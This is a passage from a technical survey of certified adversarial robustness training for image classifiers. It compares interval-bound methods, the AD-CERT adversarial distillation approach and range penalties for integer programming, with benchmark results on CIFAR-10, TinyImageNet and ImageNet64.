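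At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the front and differed little. Interval training and CROWN-IBP were best where standard accuracy was high, while SABR and MTL-IBP were best where certified accuracy was high. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that performance at larger radii has stalled. They also found that the older methods benefited from a gradual shift from ordinary to interval loss, which Gowal and colleagues used in 2018 but later work dropped. With such settings, CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy at 2/255 rose by nearly six points over the best earlier results.

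The study also examined the common practice of choosing settings on the test images, which De Palma and colleagues acknowledge following. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for their main results, to remain comparable with earlier work. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with 20% of the training images set aside for validation, the new fronts were worse everywhere. Published accuracies therefore probably overstate how well these methods do on new images, though training on fewer images may account for part of the difference.

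Lowering the verification time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged and reduced the time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that future methods aim to produce networks that a verifier can certify quickly.

### Adversarial distillation

Another paper from June 2026 changes the attack side of the mixture. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a teacher. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a teacher on attacks and then train a student of the same architecture with the loss

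(1 − α) · KL(teacher at x ‖ student at x_adv) + α · L_IBP(x, ε)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. This term thus trains the student to give the same answer on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one. The method, called AD-CERT, uses only this term at α = 0 and becomes interval training at α = 1.

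The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target for the margins between classes, whereas ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling towards zero as the margins grow. If the teacher gives two classes 90% and 9%, the optimal margin between them is log 10, or about 2.3, and the imitation term penalises a larger one. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

AD-CERT reached certified accuracies of 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% at 8/255 and 28.19% on TinyImageNet. These are the highest values for ReLU networks in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, but the leads over MTL-IBP are 0.67, 0.43 and 0.46 points, and the evidence for an advantage is weak. Melis and colleagues certified their own networks with α,β-CROWN but took the MTL-IBP figures from CTBench, where MN-BaB left 3.28%, 0.61% and 0.76% of the images neither certified nor successfully attacked. A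 different verifier might have certified enough of these images to close the gap. The comparison also leaves out the better settings that Kaulen and colleagues found in the same month.

The comparison with CC-DIST, an earlier method in which the student imitates the teacher's internal features, also depends on the settings. When both methods used the same teacher and the settings that Melis and colleagues had chosen for AD-CERT, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of the images at 2/255 and CC-DIST certified 59.80%. The original CC-DIST result was 64.60%, with a standard accuracy of 81.55%, compared with 79.21% for AD-CERT.

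### Narrow ranges for integer programming

Certified training uses the hidden neuron ranges only as a step towards a bound on the margins. In April 2026, Tsay made the ranges themselves a target. His networks stand in for expensive functions in problems for a mixed-integer solver, so there are no classes or margins, and a single box covers all permitted inputs. The loss is the mean squared error plus a weighted penalty, for which Tsay proposes three forms:

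- the total width of the hidden neuron ranges, as computed by the interval rule;
- a measure of how many neurons are unstable;
- the gap between the network's output at a training point and the value that the solver's linear relaxation permits there.

The first penalty shrinks the coefficients l and u in the solver's constraints, the second reduces the number of binary variables, and the third measures the slack directly. Solving the relaxed problem also gives dual variables, which measure how the optimum responds to small changes in the constraints. Training uses these variables to compute the gradient.

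In the best case, the penalties cut the solver's running time by four orders of magnitude compared with a network trained without them, while accuracy remained competitive.

### The remaining gap

The next table compares AD-CERT with the attack-trained teachers and with standard training on the same seven-layer architecture. AutoAttack is a fixed combination of strong attacks. All figures are percentages of the test images.

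| Data and radius | Standard training: ordinary accuracy | Teacher: ordinary / AutoAttack | AD-CERT: ordinary / AutoAttack / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 / 93.83 | 98.85 / 94.64 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 / 72.41 | 79.21 / 68.39 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 73.55 / 41.99 | 53.69 / 36.69 / 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 / 33.16 | 40.06 / 31.14 / 28.19 |

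On MNIST, the certified network withstood more attacks than its teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its ordinary accuracy was 20 points lower than the teacher's and 38 points lower than that of a network with standard training. The verifier could not certify the teachers on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image.

A perfect verifier would add little to these certified accuracies, at most 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.9 points at 8/255, because it could not certify images that AutoAttack caused the network to misclassify. Larger gains would have to come from better training or a different architecture. SortNet, which has no ReLUs and whose outputs can never change by more than its inputs, reached 40.39% certified and 54.84% standard accuracy at 8/255, but only 56.94% certified accuracy at 2/255.

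ImageNet64 is the largest data set in these comparisons. Exp-IBP reached a standard accuracy of 22.73% on it and certified 13.30% of its test images at 1/255, more than twice the 6.13% that Gowal and colleagues certified in 2018. De Palma and colleagues expect smaller values of α to do better, but they ran branch and bound only on networks with α of at least 0.05 because of the computation required. For comparison, they cite an attack-trained network that kept 57.70% accuracy under attack on ImageNet at 4/255, a radius four times as large.

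The networks have grown much less than the data sets. Nearly all the results in this section come from the seven-layer convolutional architecture that Shi and colleagues used in 2021, or from a version twice as wide.
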